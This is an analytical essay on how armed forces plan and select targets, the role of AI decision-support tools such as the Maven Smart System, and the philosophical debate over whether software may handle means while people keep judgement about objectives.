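# Which military planning and targeting decisions AI decision-support systems may make

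## How armed forces plan and choose targets, and where AI tools assist

Military targeting means choosing what an armed force will attack or otherwise act against, and by what means. Staffs have used computers in this work for decades. Since about 2017 they have also used artificial intelligence to spot vehicles in drone footage, forecast where an enemy unit will move, rank possible targets, propose a weapon for each and, most recently, draft plans in ordinary English. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits one AI system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

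People still formally approve strikes, but how much of the decision-making they should keep is disputed. A common proposal is that software may work out how to achieve an objective, while people choose the objectives and judge what harm is acceptable. Whether that division makes sense depends a good deal on what the decisions are, who makes them now, and where software enters the process.

### From a political aim to an attack

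Military planners describe a strategy in terms of ends, ways and means. The ends are the outcomes a government or commander wants, the ways are the courses of action (complete candidate plans) that might achieve them, and the means are the troops, weapons and other resources available. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* adds risk to the list and treats targeting as the step that turns a strategy into specific actions.

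In a hypothetical case, a government's political aim is to make a neighbour withdraw its army from an occupied province. The government gives its commander a military objective that should serve this aim, such as leaving the occupying army unable to supply itself within two months. The commander's staff work up several courses of action: block the roads, attack the fuel supply, or retake the province on the ground. The commander chooses to attack the fuel supply. Analysts then study it as a system of components (refineries, depots, pipelines) and the elements within each one (such as the control room of a pumping station). They put one pumping station on a target list, an air staff assigns an aircraft and a bomb, and a pilot attacks. Afterwards, somebody checks whether the fuel has stopped flowing.

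In this chain, the means one person chooses becomes the next person's objective. A commander decides to cut the fuel supply to force a withdrawal, and the analyst comparing pumping stations then takes cutting the supply as the objective.

In the US Air Force's view, even a target that is crucial to an enemy system matters only as far as it enables something the adversary does that stands in the way of the objective. Planners who forget this end up matching available bombs to available targets, which the Air Force's manual dismisses as "target servicing". Acting against a target does not have to mean bombing it. The manual gives the example of a commander who wants to hide troop movements from an enemy that buys satellite pictures. Before the fighting starts, diplomats might persuade the country selling the pictures to stop, or the government might buy up the bandwidth itself.

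### The targeting cycle

Armed forces repeat this work continuously, in what they call a targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an edition of the American manual that the military has since revised, divides the cycle into six phases:

1. **Commander's objectives, guidance and intent.** The joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, sets priorities, criteria for identifying targets and the actions that subordinates may take against them. The commander may also delegate the authority to validate targets or to approve the final list.
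2. **Target development and prioritisation.** Analysts examine target systems down to their elements and work out what action, for how long, would produce the effect the commander wants. Subordinate commands nominate targets for a prioritised list.
3. **Capabilities analysis.** Staff compare the available weapons and other tools with the critical elements of each target.
4. **Commander's decision and force assignment.** Commanders match approved targets to particular forces, sensors and weapons.
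5. **Mission planning and force execution.** Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. **Combat assessment.** Analysts judge whether the attacks had the intended effect, and their findings feed the next round.

The phases overlap in practice and involve many specialists, including intelligence officers, operators, logisticians, and military lawyers who advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses the cycle to four phases (goals, target identification, execution, assessment). It notes that force is used during execution, but the decision to use it may originate in any of the first three phases. A tool that only helps to compile a list of targets can therefore contribute to the decision to attack.

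The targeting process depends heavily on how much time is available. In deliberate targeting, staff know of a target early enough to include it in a plan, either with a scheduled time of attack or "on call" for when it is needed. Dynamic targeting handles targets that meet the commander's criteria but turn up too late to be included, usually within the current 24-hour period. It compresses the targeting cycle into six steps: find, fix (establish the location), track, target, engage and assess. Both kinds of targeting can apply to mobile targets, since planners can schedule an attack on a mobile launcher if they learn of it in time. The US Air Force says it is a mistake to assume, as people often do, that deliberate targeting is for buildings and dynamic targeting is for things that move.

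Armed forces give two groups of targets special handling. Time-sensitive targets are fleeting or dangerous enough to require an immediate response, which creates pressure to work faster. Targets are classed as sensitive when the likely harm to civilians or the political consequences cross a threshold for notifying national authorities. Decisions about sensitive targets move up the hierarchy, which usually takes longer. A single target can belong to both groups.

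### The moral and legal limits

Just war theory is the philosophical tradition concerned with when war can be morally permissible and how soldiers may fight it. One main part, the justice of going to war (*jus ad bellum*), covers whether a state has a just cause, legitimate authority, and a reasonable prospect of success, whether it has exhausted peaceful alternatives, and whether the good at stake is worth the destruction. The other, the justice of conduct in war (*jus in bello*), covers whom soldiers may attack and how much harm they may do to others in the process. On the traditional view the two are independent, so a soldier can fight justly in an unjust war. Some recent philosophers, most prominently Jeff McMahan, deny this.

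International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in fighting, and three of its rules bear directly on targeting:

- **Distinction**: attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives.
- **Proportionality**: attackers may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
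- **Precautions**: attackers must do what is feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and must take feasible steps in choosing weapons, timing and method to reduce civilian harm.

In the invented case, distinction requires planners to determine whether the pumping station serves the occupying army. Proportionality requires them to weigh the harm to the hospital whose generators draw on the same pipeline against the advantage of stopping the tanks. Precautions might require them to check the site again before the strike, or to attack at night when the workers have gone home.

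These duties arise well before anyone releases a weapon. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) trace how the duty of precautions applies within the cycle. They argue that AI tools increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, although their makers and users often present them as mere aids. If that is right, the tools are used at stages where the law requires someone to verify targets and weigh the expected harm to civilians.

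### What a decision-support system is

A decision-support system is software that informs, ranks or recommends options for a person who formally makes the decision. It need not use AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed by a fixed formula. Systems that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data have become more common, and their users often cannot reconstruct how an input led to an output.

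Militaries have also delegated planning work to machines for decades. In 1991, at the start of Operation Desert Storm, the US military introduced the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), an AI program for scheduling the transport of people and supplies. Its developers had built the prototype in eight weeks. Planners used it to move forces from bases in Europe to Saudi Arabia, checking whether plans were feasible and revising them quickly when circumstances changed. According to an often repeated estimate, by 1995 DART had saved as much money as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent on AI over the previous thirty years. DART's task was more clear-cut than most targeting problems because people had already decided what had to reach Saudi Arabia and why, and scheduling errors were easy to spot, such as a ship in the wrong port.

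An autonomous weapon system differs from a decision-support system in that, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI either, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun write that autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase, whereas decision-support systems can assist almost anywhere in the cycle. They think using decision-support systems to set the overall goals is still more aspiration than fact, though. They also point out that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

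Because this second difference depends on what the person does, the same machine can fall on either side of the boundary. The American Patriot missile battery is a decision-support system in manual mode, where an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode it engages by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn that the word "support" can mislead, because it suggests that the software strengthens the human role, when in some uses the software appears to weaken it.

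The outputs of these systems fall into five kinds.

| Output | Example in targeting | Phases where it mainly assists |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying | A vision model boxes an object in drone video and labels it a rocket launcher | 2, 5, 6 |
| Predicting | A model forecasts where a convoy will be in an hour, or what a given bomb would damage | 2, 3, 5 |
| Ranking | Software orders candidate targets by priority, or aircraft by time to reach a target | 2, 3, 4 |
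| Generating options | Software proposes a pairing of weapon and target, or a whole course of action | 3, 4, 5 |
| Drafting justifications | A language model writes up why a target matters and what effect an attack should have | 2, 4 |

Blanchard and Bruun use a coarser scheme in which systems describe, predict or recommend. Recommendation covers two tasks worth separating. When software ranks ten aircraft from a list that somebody else supplied, an officer can still look at the nine below the top choice. Software that generates courses of action also determines which options are on the list, so an officer may never learn of a plan it left out.

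AI-drafted justifications deserve a separate row because people later in the targeting process rely on them. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff procedure, a target nomination includes the reasoning that connects the target to the desired effect. If a model writes that reasoning, the reviewer is checking the machine's proposal against reasoning that the machine also produced. This kind of output also has the least public documentation.

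### The Maven Smart System

The best documented current system is the American Maven Smart System, a software platform that came out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to help analysts who had far more drone video than they could watch. Google, an early contractor, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industrial partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a fairly full account of how the system works.

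The platform combines drone and satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a good deal since. Computer-vision models scan the imagery and put yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select one, see which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result on the same screen. Stanley said in March 2026 that staff used to do this across eight or nine systems and copy detections between them by hand.

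In the table's terms, that is detection followed by ranking. The language models extend the platform to the remaining rows. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, find patterns across thousands of detections over time, and develop courses of action. A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed part of this in *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, telling Breaking Defense that Maven can sift libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. The Pentagon would not give examples from the Iran war.

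Until 2026 Maven's language model was Claude, made by Anthropic. During contract talks Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase Claude out. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel confirmed in March that his service would not use Claude in Maven. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Claims about what Maven does with one language model may therefore not hold for its replacement.

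Maven is now used for much more than targeting. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, a remark that prompted Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, force readiness, budgeting and simulation among the newer uses, so the system that proposes strikes now also does the logistics planning that DART once did.

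### How many targets, and according to whom

Maven's speed is the main reason commanders want it, and the figures in circulation are of very uneven quality.

Officials have given some of these figures on the record. Stanley gave the total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. Central Command has claimed 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, the day on which a strike also killed at least 175 people at a school in Minab. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at the conference Harper covered that Maven's users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. These figures count strikes and accounts, and don't measure how much the software contributed. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson also says that hitting a thousand targets in a day does not have to be the work of AI. At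 the time, Central Command was saying publicly only that it used "a variety of AI tools" and that these sometimes cut processes from days or hours to seconds. Manson reported that the tools were Maven and Claude, and Stanley has since named Maven publicly.

The before-and-after comparison comes from journalism. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. CSIS repeats a similar claim from her book, in which an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Nobody has published a measurement to support either claim. The two may well be a single estimate from one unnamed person, since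 1,000 to 5,000 is exactly fivefold and both reach the public through the same reporter.

An even higher figure deserves less weight because it is secondhand. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* cites another outlet's report of a speech in which the agency's director said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Running around the clock at that rate, Maven would generate 24,000 a day, nearly five times Manson's figure, so the two figures probably measure different things.

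The evidence for savings in manpower is somewhat stronger. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But these were exercises, and matching the earlier cell's output does not show that 20 people examined each target as closely as 2,000 had.

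The campaign also struck far fewer targets than could be processed. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that after three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, which fits Stanley's total. That is at most a tenth of the 5,000 capacity. Shortages of aircraft and munitions, a limited supply of worthwhile targets, or officers rejecting recommendations could explain the gap, but the published figures can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. The rate at which people reject the software's proposals would be much better evidence of who is deciding than any count of targets. Manson gives only one example of how people respond to the proposals, and it is not encouraging. An Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

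## Means-ends reasoning and judgement about objectives

From here on, "the division" means the proposal that AI may do means-ends reasoning in war while people keep judgement about objectives. Means-ends reasoning is working out which actions would best achieve an objective the reasoner takes as given. Judgement about objectives is deciding which objectives are worth pursuing, how to weigh them against each other, and what nobody may do to achieve them.

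### Philosophical sources

Aristotle drew this distinction in the fourth century BC, when he wrote in *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor takes healing for granted as the end and considers how to achieve it, and the orator and the statesman treat their own ends the same way. Aristotle also ranks ends. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves strategy, and strategy, whose end is victory, serves politics. The bridle-maker works towards an objective that somebody higher up has chosen, much as the analyst comparing pumping stations does.

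The Greek phrase that Aristotle's translators render as "means" is literally "the things towards the end", and many scholars now think it includes working out what the end consists in. For example, a doctor who takes health as the goal may still have to decide what health would be for a ninety-year-old patient. If these scholars are right, Aristotle gives little support for assigning the means to one party and the ends to another.

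David Hume made this distinction more sharply in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that people use reason to discover what is true, but their ends come from the passions. A desire can be unreasonable in only two ways: it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or it leads a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise it is not contrary to reason, even if it is a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. By this standard, a commander who bombs an empty depot, or uses bombs too small to damage a full one, has made an error of reason. A commander who is indifferent to the families living next door has made no such error, and better intelligence would not correct that indifference. Hume still thought such people were to blame, but he based that judgement on moral feeling rather than reason.

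In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber distinguished instrumentally rational action, in which people choose means by their expected results, from value-rational action, in which they act because they believe in the value of the act itself, whatever its prospects. A soldier who refuses to shoot a prisoner, though the prisoner will slow the unit down and may betray its position, is acting value-rationally. Judgement about objectives therefore has to cover forbidden means as well as chosen goals, and an officer who gives a planning tool only a list of goals has left out the forbidden means.

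In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz separated the political purpose of a war, which is what the government wants to gain by it, from the military aim, which is what its forces try to achieve in it. In the hypothetical case of the occupied province, the purpose is the neighbour's withdrawal and the aim is to leave the occupying army unable to supply itself. Clausewitz thought the purpose should govern both the aim and the effort spent on it. Forces can fully achieve the aim and still fail to achieve the purpose, if the tanks run out of fuel but the neighbour fights on. Choosing an aim that will serve the purpose is means-ends reasoning, though, so a literal reading of the division between means-ends reasoning and judgement about objectives would let software choose the aim.

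All four writers describe kinds of thinking that a single person or state does together. The division assigns them to different parties, so it must specify what each passes to the other.

### Prediction and judgement

The most developed account comes from economics, in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) by Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer. They break a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data are facts about the world. Prediction uses them to fill in missing information, which includes recognising a vehicle in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. Judgement is "the specification of payoffs", or deciding how good or bad each possible result would be. Action carries out the choice. They match these parts to the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) that military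 writers use.

Lindsay gives a more everyday example in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. A forecasting system can give the probability of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying the umbrella, neither of which can be determined from weather data.

The distinction goes back to *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), which uses the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. The decision is easy if the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent. Otherwise, it has to know how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer's payment and how bad it would be to approve a fraudulent one. Uncertainty makes judgement more demanding because somebody has to say how much better one outcome is than another, not just rank them.

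In military terms, the division can take the form of a rule for choosing a course of action:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a, d)\,V(o)$$

Here $A$ is the set of available courses of action, $o$ is a possible outcome and $d$ is the data. $P(o \mid a, d)$ is the probability of that outcome if the force takes action $a$, and $V(o)$ is its value. For each action, one multiplies the probability of every outcome by its value and adds up the results. The chosen action, $a^{*}$, is the one with the highest sum. Under the division, software supplies every $P$ and people supply every $V$. Software can also do the arithmetic. The formula does not specify who draws up the list $A$ or who decides which outcomes to include, and critics who doubt that means and objectives can be separated emphasize this gap.

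### Why cheaper prediction might make judgement more valuable

Goldfarb and Lindsay's main claim is that AI makes people more important in war. They reason from complements, which are goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, for example, people buy more of it and want more butter. Similarly, AI makes predictions easier to produce, and because each prediction is useful only to someone who knows what the outcomes are worth, demand for judgement rises.

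Agrawal and colleagues work this out in a simple model. A decision-maker can take a safe action with a known payoff, or a risky action whose payoff depends on which of two states the world is in. She does not know the risky action's payoff in either state until she has thought about it, and they call this thinking "judgement".

Suppose, for illustration, that the safe action is worth 6, that the two states are equally likely, and that in each state the risky action is independently as likely to be worth 10 as 0. With neither prediction nor judgement, the decision-maker expects 5 from the risky action, so she chooses the safe one and gets 6. A perfect forecast of the state does not help, because she still doesn't know what the risky action would be worth in it. If she has worked out what the risky action is worth in each state but has no forecast, her average rises to 7, because a quarter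 of the time she finds that it is worth 10 in both states and takes it, and otherwise she chooses the safe action. With a perfect forecast as well, she averages 8, so the forecast adds one point, but only once somebody has made the judgement.

In the model, better prediction raises the value of judgement only when judgement is neither too slow nor too easy. When judgement takes too long, the decision-maker falls back on the safe action, and the forecast is again worthless. When judgement is easy, prediction and judgement become substitutes, so improving one makes improving the other less valuable.

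An officer with a fleeting target may well have no time to think about payoffs, and may not have a safe default either, because holding fire can also lead to deaths. The easiest course may be to accept whatever the software recommends. Even where judgement becomes more valuable, an armed force won't necessarily make more time for it.

Who makes these judgements also depends on whether they can be made in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that if commanders can specify exactly what to do in each situation, one judgement covers thousands of cases, which favours automation and concentrates authority at the top. If they cannot, someone must make a new judgement for each prediction, often a junior person close to the fighting. That person needs to understand some of the politics of the war and recognise when the data behind a prediction are unreliable.

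### A worked example

A commander wants to delay an enemy brigade moving towards the front. Planning software offers three options and, for each, predicts the probability of success and the number of civilians the attack would kill.

- Option A succeeds with probability 0.9, with 12 expected civilian deaths.
- Option B succeeds with probability 0.7, with 2 expected deaths.
- Option C succeeds with probability 0.5, with no expected deaths.

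Let a successful delay be worth 100 points and let each civilian death cost $w$ points. The sum in the formula then reduces to

$$\text{score} = 100p - w \times \text{expected deaths}$$

where $p$ is the probability of success. The scores are $90 - 12w$ for A, $70 - 2w$ for B and 50 for C. A has the highest score when $w$ is below 2, B when it is between 2 and 10, and C when it is above 10.

| Weight on each death | A | B | C | Choice |
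|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 1$ | 78 | 68 | 50 | A |
| $w = 5$ | 30 | 60 | 50 | B |
| $w = 15$ | −90 | 40 | 50 | C |

The choice changes from row to row even though the predictions stay the same. At $w = 2$ a certain delay is worth 50 civilian lives, and at $w = 10$ it is worth ten. The commander cannot determine which of these is right from the software's data about roads, bombs or buildings.

Lindsay makes a similar point about a real war in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*. People have blamed excessive civilian deaths in Gaza on Lavender, an Israeli system that flags suspected militants. He thinks Israel's lax rules of engagement probably mattered more than any tendency to defer to the software. In the example's terms, he puts more of the blame on $w$ than on the predictions.

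Using a single weight is itself a moral assumption. It makes the twelfth death count as much as the first, and treats twelve certain deaths as equal to a one-in-ten chance of 120. It also allows a large enough military gain to outweigh any number of deaths. Weber's value-rational soldier would reject that, and so would a commander who sets a fixed limit. If the commander rules out any attack with more than five expected deaths, A is excluded before scoring, and the choice at $w = 1$ becomes B. Somebody has to decide whether to use a weight, a limit or both, and if a planning tool accepts only a value for $w$, that decision was made when the tool was designed.

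### The argument for the division

The case for the division can be set out in four steps:

1. AI can do means-ends reasoning in war well enough.
2. This reasoning can be separated from judgement about objectives.
3. Only people may make judgements about objectives.
4. Therefore AI may settle the means, and people must settle the objectives.

If premise 1 fails for some task, AI should not settle the means for that task, though people must still settle the objectives. If premise 2 fails, AI that settles the means also settles part of the objectives, which premise 3 forbids. The argument also assumes that nothing else rules out using AI for a task it does well.

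Goldfarb and Lindsay mostly predict what armed forces will need, while the conclusion is about what armed forces may do, so they do not defend the whole argument. Their economics does not establish premise 3 either, because Agrawal and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that only humans can judge. Philosophers who think machines might make moral judgements dispute the premise.

Officials sometimes describe AI's role in terms close to the division. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make better decisions faster, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. But sifting data is a smaller task than deciding the means. The case for tools that rank targets and draft courses of action depends on premise 1 in full.

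### Whether AI is good enough at means-ends reasoning

A wrong prediction can change which plan scores highest, just as a different weight can. Suppose the commander has settled on $w = 5$, and the software recommends B with a score of 60. Several families have moved into a warehouse beside the road, which raises B's expected toll from 2 deaths to 6, but the software's data do not include them. B's true score is therefore 40, so C, at 50, is the better plan under the commander's own weight.

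How good planning software needs to be depends partly on how well people do the same work, and they do it rather badly. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman examined the probability judgements of about 2,000 national security officials and found them "overwhelmingly overconfident". It is hard to judge a single estimate, because a general who gives a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses may have estimated poorly or been unlucky. Friedman explains that the usual solution is to collect many such estimates and check how often the predicted event happened. Anyone who wanted to establish premise 1 could score planning software in the same way, but none of the published figures on Maven is such a score.

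War makes such scoring difficult because it supplies a great many observations and few comparable outcomes. No archive holds thousands of campaigns in which an occupying army lost its fuel and then did or did not go home. Goldfarb and Lindsay's later journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), accordingly warns that the good data and clear judgement on which commercial AI relies may be missing in war. Their earlier paper sorts tasks by these two conditions:

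| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **People can define the judgement in advance** | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **The judgement is difficult** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

The top right cell is the dangerous one for targeting, because a machine with a clear goal will pursue it even when its information is poor. Planning may also not fit well under "plentiful data". Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves say that the many reports are hard to interpret and may stop being relevant when the mission changes.

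Lindsay examines whether war meets eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell identified as favourable to machine learning. They include large sets of matched inputs and outputs, clear feedback on well-defined goals, and a task that does not change quickly and requires neither long chains of reasoning from background knowledge nor a detailed explanation. He finds nearly all of the conditions hard to meet in war. The main exception is tolerance for error, though there is none in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation.

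His comparison predates current language models, and some parts of it hold up better than others. These models are now fairly good at long reasoning from general knowledge, and they can write an explanation for anything they propose, although that explanation may not reflect how they arrived at the proposal. But the lack of comparable cases and the unclear feedback are features of war, so a better model doesn't remove them.

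War also differs from most commercial uses of AI because an opponent wants the predictions to fail. In the Georgia Tech article, Lindsay recalls Operation Igloo White, in which the US military fed sensor data into a central computer to direct air strikes on supply lines during the Vietnam War. Vietnamese decoys often misled the system. An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes marines who evaded a DARPA human-movement detector by doing somersaults and hiding under cardboard boxes. Engineers can retrain a detector to recognize such tricks, but the marines would presumably then try others.

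An enemy can also make accurate predictions irrelevant. One speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* said that Iran gave up the conventional fight from the start, knowing it would lose, and used thousands of cheap drones to wage a kind of economic war. Even a model that perfectly predicted the damage to Iran's air force would have been of little use against that strategy.

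Military software may face a different enemy from the one it was built for. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising the Reagan administration's missile defence programme, and *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* revisits his reasons. Fire-control software relies on assumptions about the enemy's weapons, but the enemy can change those weapons just before the battle, and no test can reproduce the real conditions in advance. Crews usually made such software reliable by repairing it in the field, with programmers travelling to ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would be too short for that. Parnas's objection is weaker for targeting in a long war, such as a 38-day air campaign, because there is time for repairs, provided somebody checks the results and corrects the system.

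Neglect can do as much damage as deception. Vision of Humanity cites a preliminary investigation, first reported by the *New York Times*, that attributed the strike on the school in Minab to outdated intelligence. When Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) appeared in March, nobody had confirmed whether AI helped select the target. The case therefore isn't evidence against AI in particular, and old or false data mislead human analysts too. But software can spread the same error across more targets, because a team of analysts working from an old map can examine only so many sites in a day, while a system with the same map can nominate hundreds.

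Some critics reject premise 1. *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI* argues that AI cannot even complement human prediction and judgement in command effectively, reliably or safely. That claim is too strong if it covers every planning task, since DART was useful for scheduling military transport in 1991.

The premise is best judged task by task. Engineers can test what a given bomb does to a given kind of roof on a range, and each strike provides more data. Predicting which road a brigade will take is harder, because its commander may be trying to do the unexpected. The critics' case is strongest for predictions about what an enemy government intends, or whether losing its fuel will make it withdraw. Analysts reportedly already use Maven's language models to interpret an adversary's intentions, and such predictions are among the hardest to check.

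## Whether means and objectives can be separated

Premise 2 of the argument for the division is that means and objectives can be separated. If working out the means also settled part of the objective, the argument would fail even if the software predicted perfectly. Critics have four main reasons to doubt the premise: objectives are vague until people consider how to achieve them, the same thing can be a means for one person and an objective for another, some means are wrong whatever they achieve, and engineers make value choices when they configure software.

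### Vague objectives

Whoever chooses a plan for carrying out an order to secure a city also decides what the order means. An officer could reasonably take it to mean that no enemy unit should hold ground there, that supply convoys should be able to cross the city, or that residents should be able to walk to the market without being shot. Planning software might propose clearing the city house by house, setting up checkpoints with a night curfew, or paying a local militia to keep order. Clearing the houses removes the enemy but may leave thousands of families homeless. The checkpoints protect the convoys but make it harder to reach the market. The militia keeps the streets quiet but leaves the city to armed men whom the government may regard as criminals.

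In *Specificationism*, Millgram (2008) describes the same problem in engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their contractor invested about half a billion francs in Aramis, a transport system in which passengers would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without intermediate stops. A commuter might want such a system, but this description isn't specific enough for anyone to order a part, so designing the system includes finishing deciding what one wants.

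Philosophers call this kind of thinking specification. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, describes it as a relation between two ends, distinct from both applying a rule by deduction and means-ends reasoning. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, adds that a person's other ends, including conflicting ones, affect how best to specify any one of them. For example, if the government hopes to hold elections in the city next year, that is a reason to read "secure" as including the walk to the market.

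Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two senses of Aristotle's phrase for "means". One is an instrument that brings about a settled end. The other is a constituent, something whose existence already counts as achieving part of the end. If the end is a secure city, an armoured car is an instrument, while residents reaching the market safely is arguably a constituent. Software that treats both as "means" could sacrifice the residents' safety to get more armoured cars.

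John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought that even a fairly definite objective remains provisional until people know what it takes to achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She finds a log that would reach across, but it is narrow at one end and her balance is poor, so the lake becomes less attractive to her. A commander who learns how many homes clearing a city would destroy may likewise decide that the city isn't worth taking on those terms.

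Dewey thought the same about how much weight each objective should get. A man who usually buys cheap, durable suits may care more about style when he needs one for job interviews, and he may not know how much more until he sees the suits. If Dewey is right, a commander who decides how much weight to give a civilian death before seeing any plan has not finished making that judgement.

The basic rule of means-ends reasoning gives some support to this objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, one widely discussed view treats the rule as a demand for coherence, which a person can meet either by taking the necessary means or by giving up the end. Software that treats the objective as given can meet it only by taking the means.

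Defenders of the division can reply that people specify objectives and plan at different times. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, describes the common scholarly view that each act of deliberation takes some aim for granted. Aristotle's doctor takes healing for granted when deliberating, but earlier considered whether to become a doctor. Dewey himself accepted that deliberation has to hold some values fixed for the moment. People could therefore specify the objective, let the software plan, see what each plan would sacrifice and leave undone, and then revise the objective.

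This reply works, but it rules out giving the software an order and carrying out whatever plan it returns. The software must return several options, including leaving the city alone, and state what each fails to secure. The rule must also explicitly assign specification to people. Cammack rejects the common reading of Aristotle partly because the distinction between means and ends disappears if thinking about what serves an end includes deciding what counts as the end. A rule that AI may "settle the means" would fail in the same way if "means" included deciding what a secure city is.

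### Nested objectives and the Strategic Robot Problem

In the case of the occupied province, suppose the government says that AI may decide the means. This rule could permit nearly every decision or very few, depending on which objective the government starts from. If the objective is to make the neighbour withdraw, then attacking the fuel supply, choosing the pumping station and selecting the bomb are all means, so AI may decide all of them. If the objective is to destroy the pumping station, AI may decide only how to destroy it.

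Heather Roff's *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014) builds on this structure. Most of the debate about autonomous weapons at the time concerned whether a machine could avoid attacking noncombatants, and Roff thought it neglected how armed forces generate military objectives and work through a targeting process. She considers drawing up a target list with those processes "inherently strategic". She argues that a military that hands the task to a machine undermines its own command structure and makes the human role redundant. She calls this the Strategic Robot Problem and concludes that there are prudential and moral reasons for caution about more autonomy in war.

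The Allied bombing debate of early 1944 shows why a target list can be strategic. Commanders agreed that their bombers should help the coming invasion of Normandy, but some wanted to attack the French railways, to slow German reinforcements, and others wanted to attack German oil production. They disagreed partly about what the bombing would achieve. But Churchill also resisted the railway plan because it would kill many French civilians, whom the Allies were trying to liberate. Eisenhower, the supreme commander, chose the railways. If software had simply produced a list of rail yards, it would have made this choice for the Allied leaders.

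Roff's argument may apply better to today's decision-support systems than to the autonomous weapons she had in mind. People have usually decided what kind of target to attack before they activate an autonomous weapon, but decision-support systems help to draw up the target list, a task she considers part of command.

Her claim is too strong if it covers every list, though. If an officer asks for all the bridges between two towns that could carry a 60-tonne tank, the software only has to search for them, and an engineer could check the result. Deciding which of those bridges to destroy is different, because residents and ambulances use them too. A list is strategic to the extent that somebody had to decide what belonged on it and why.

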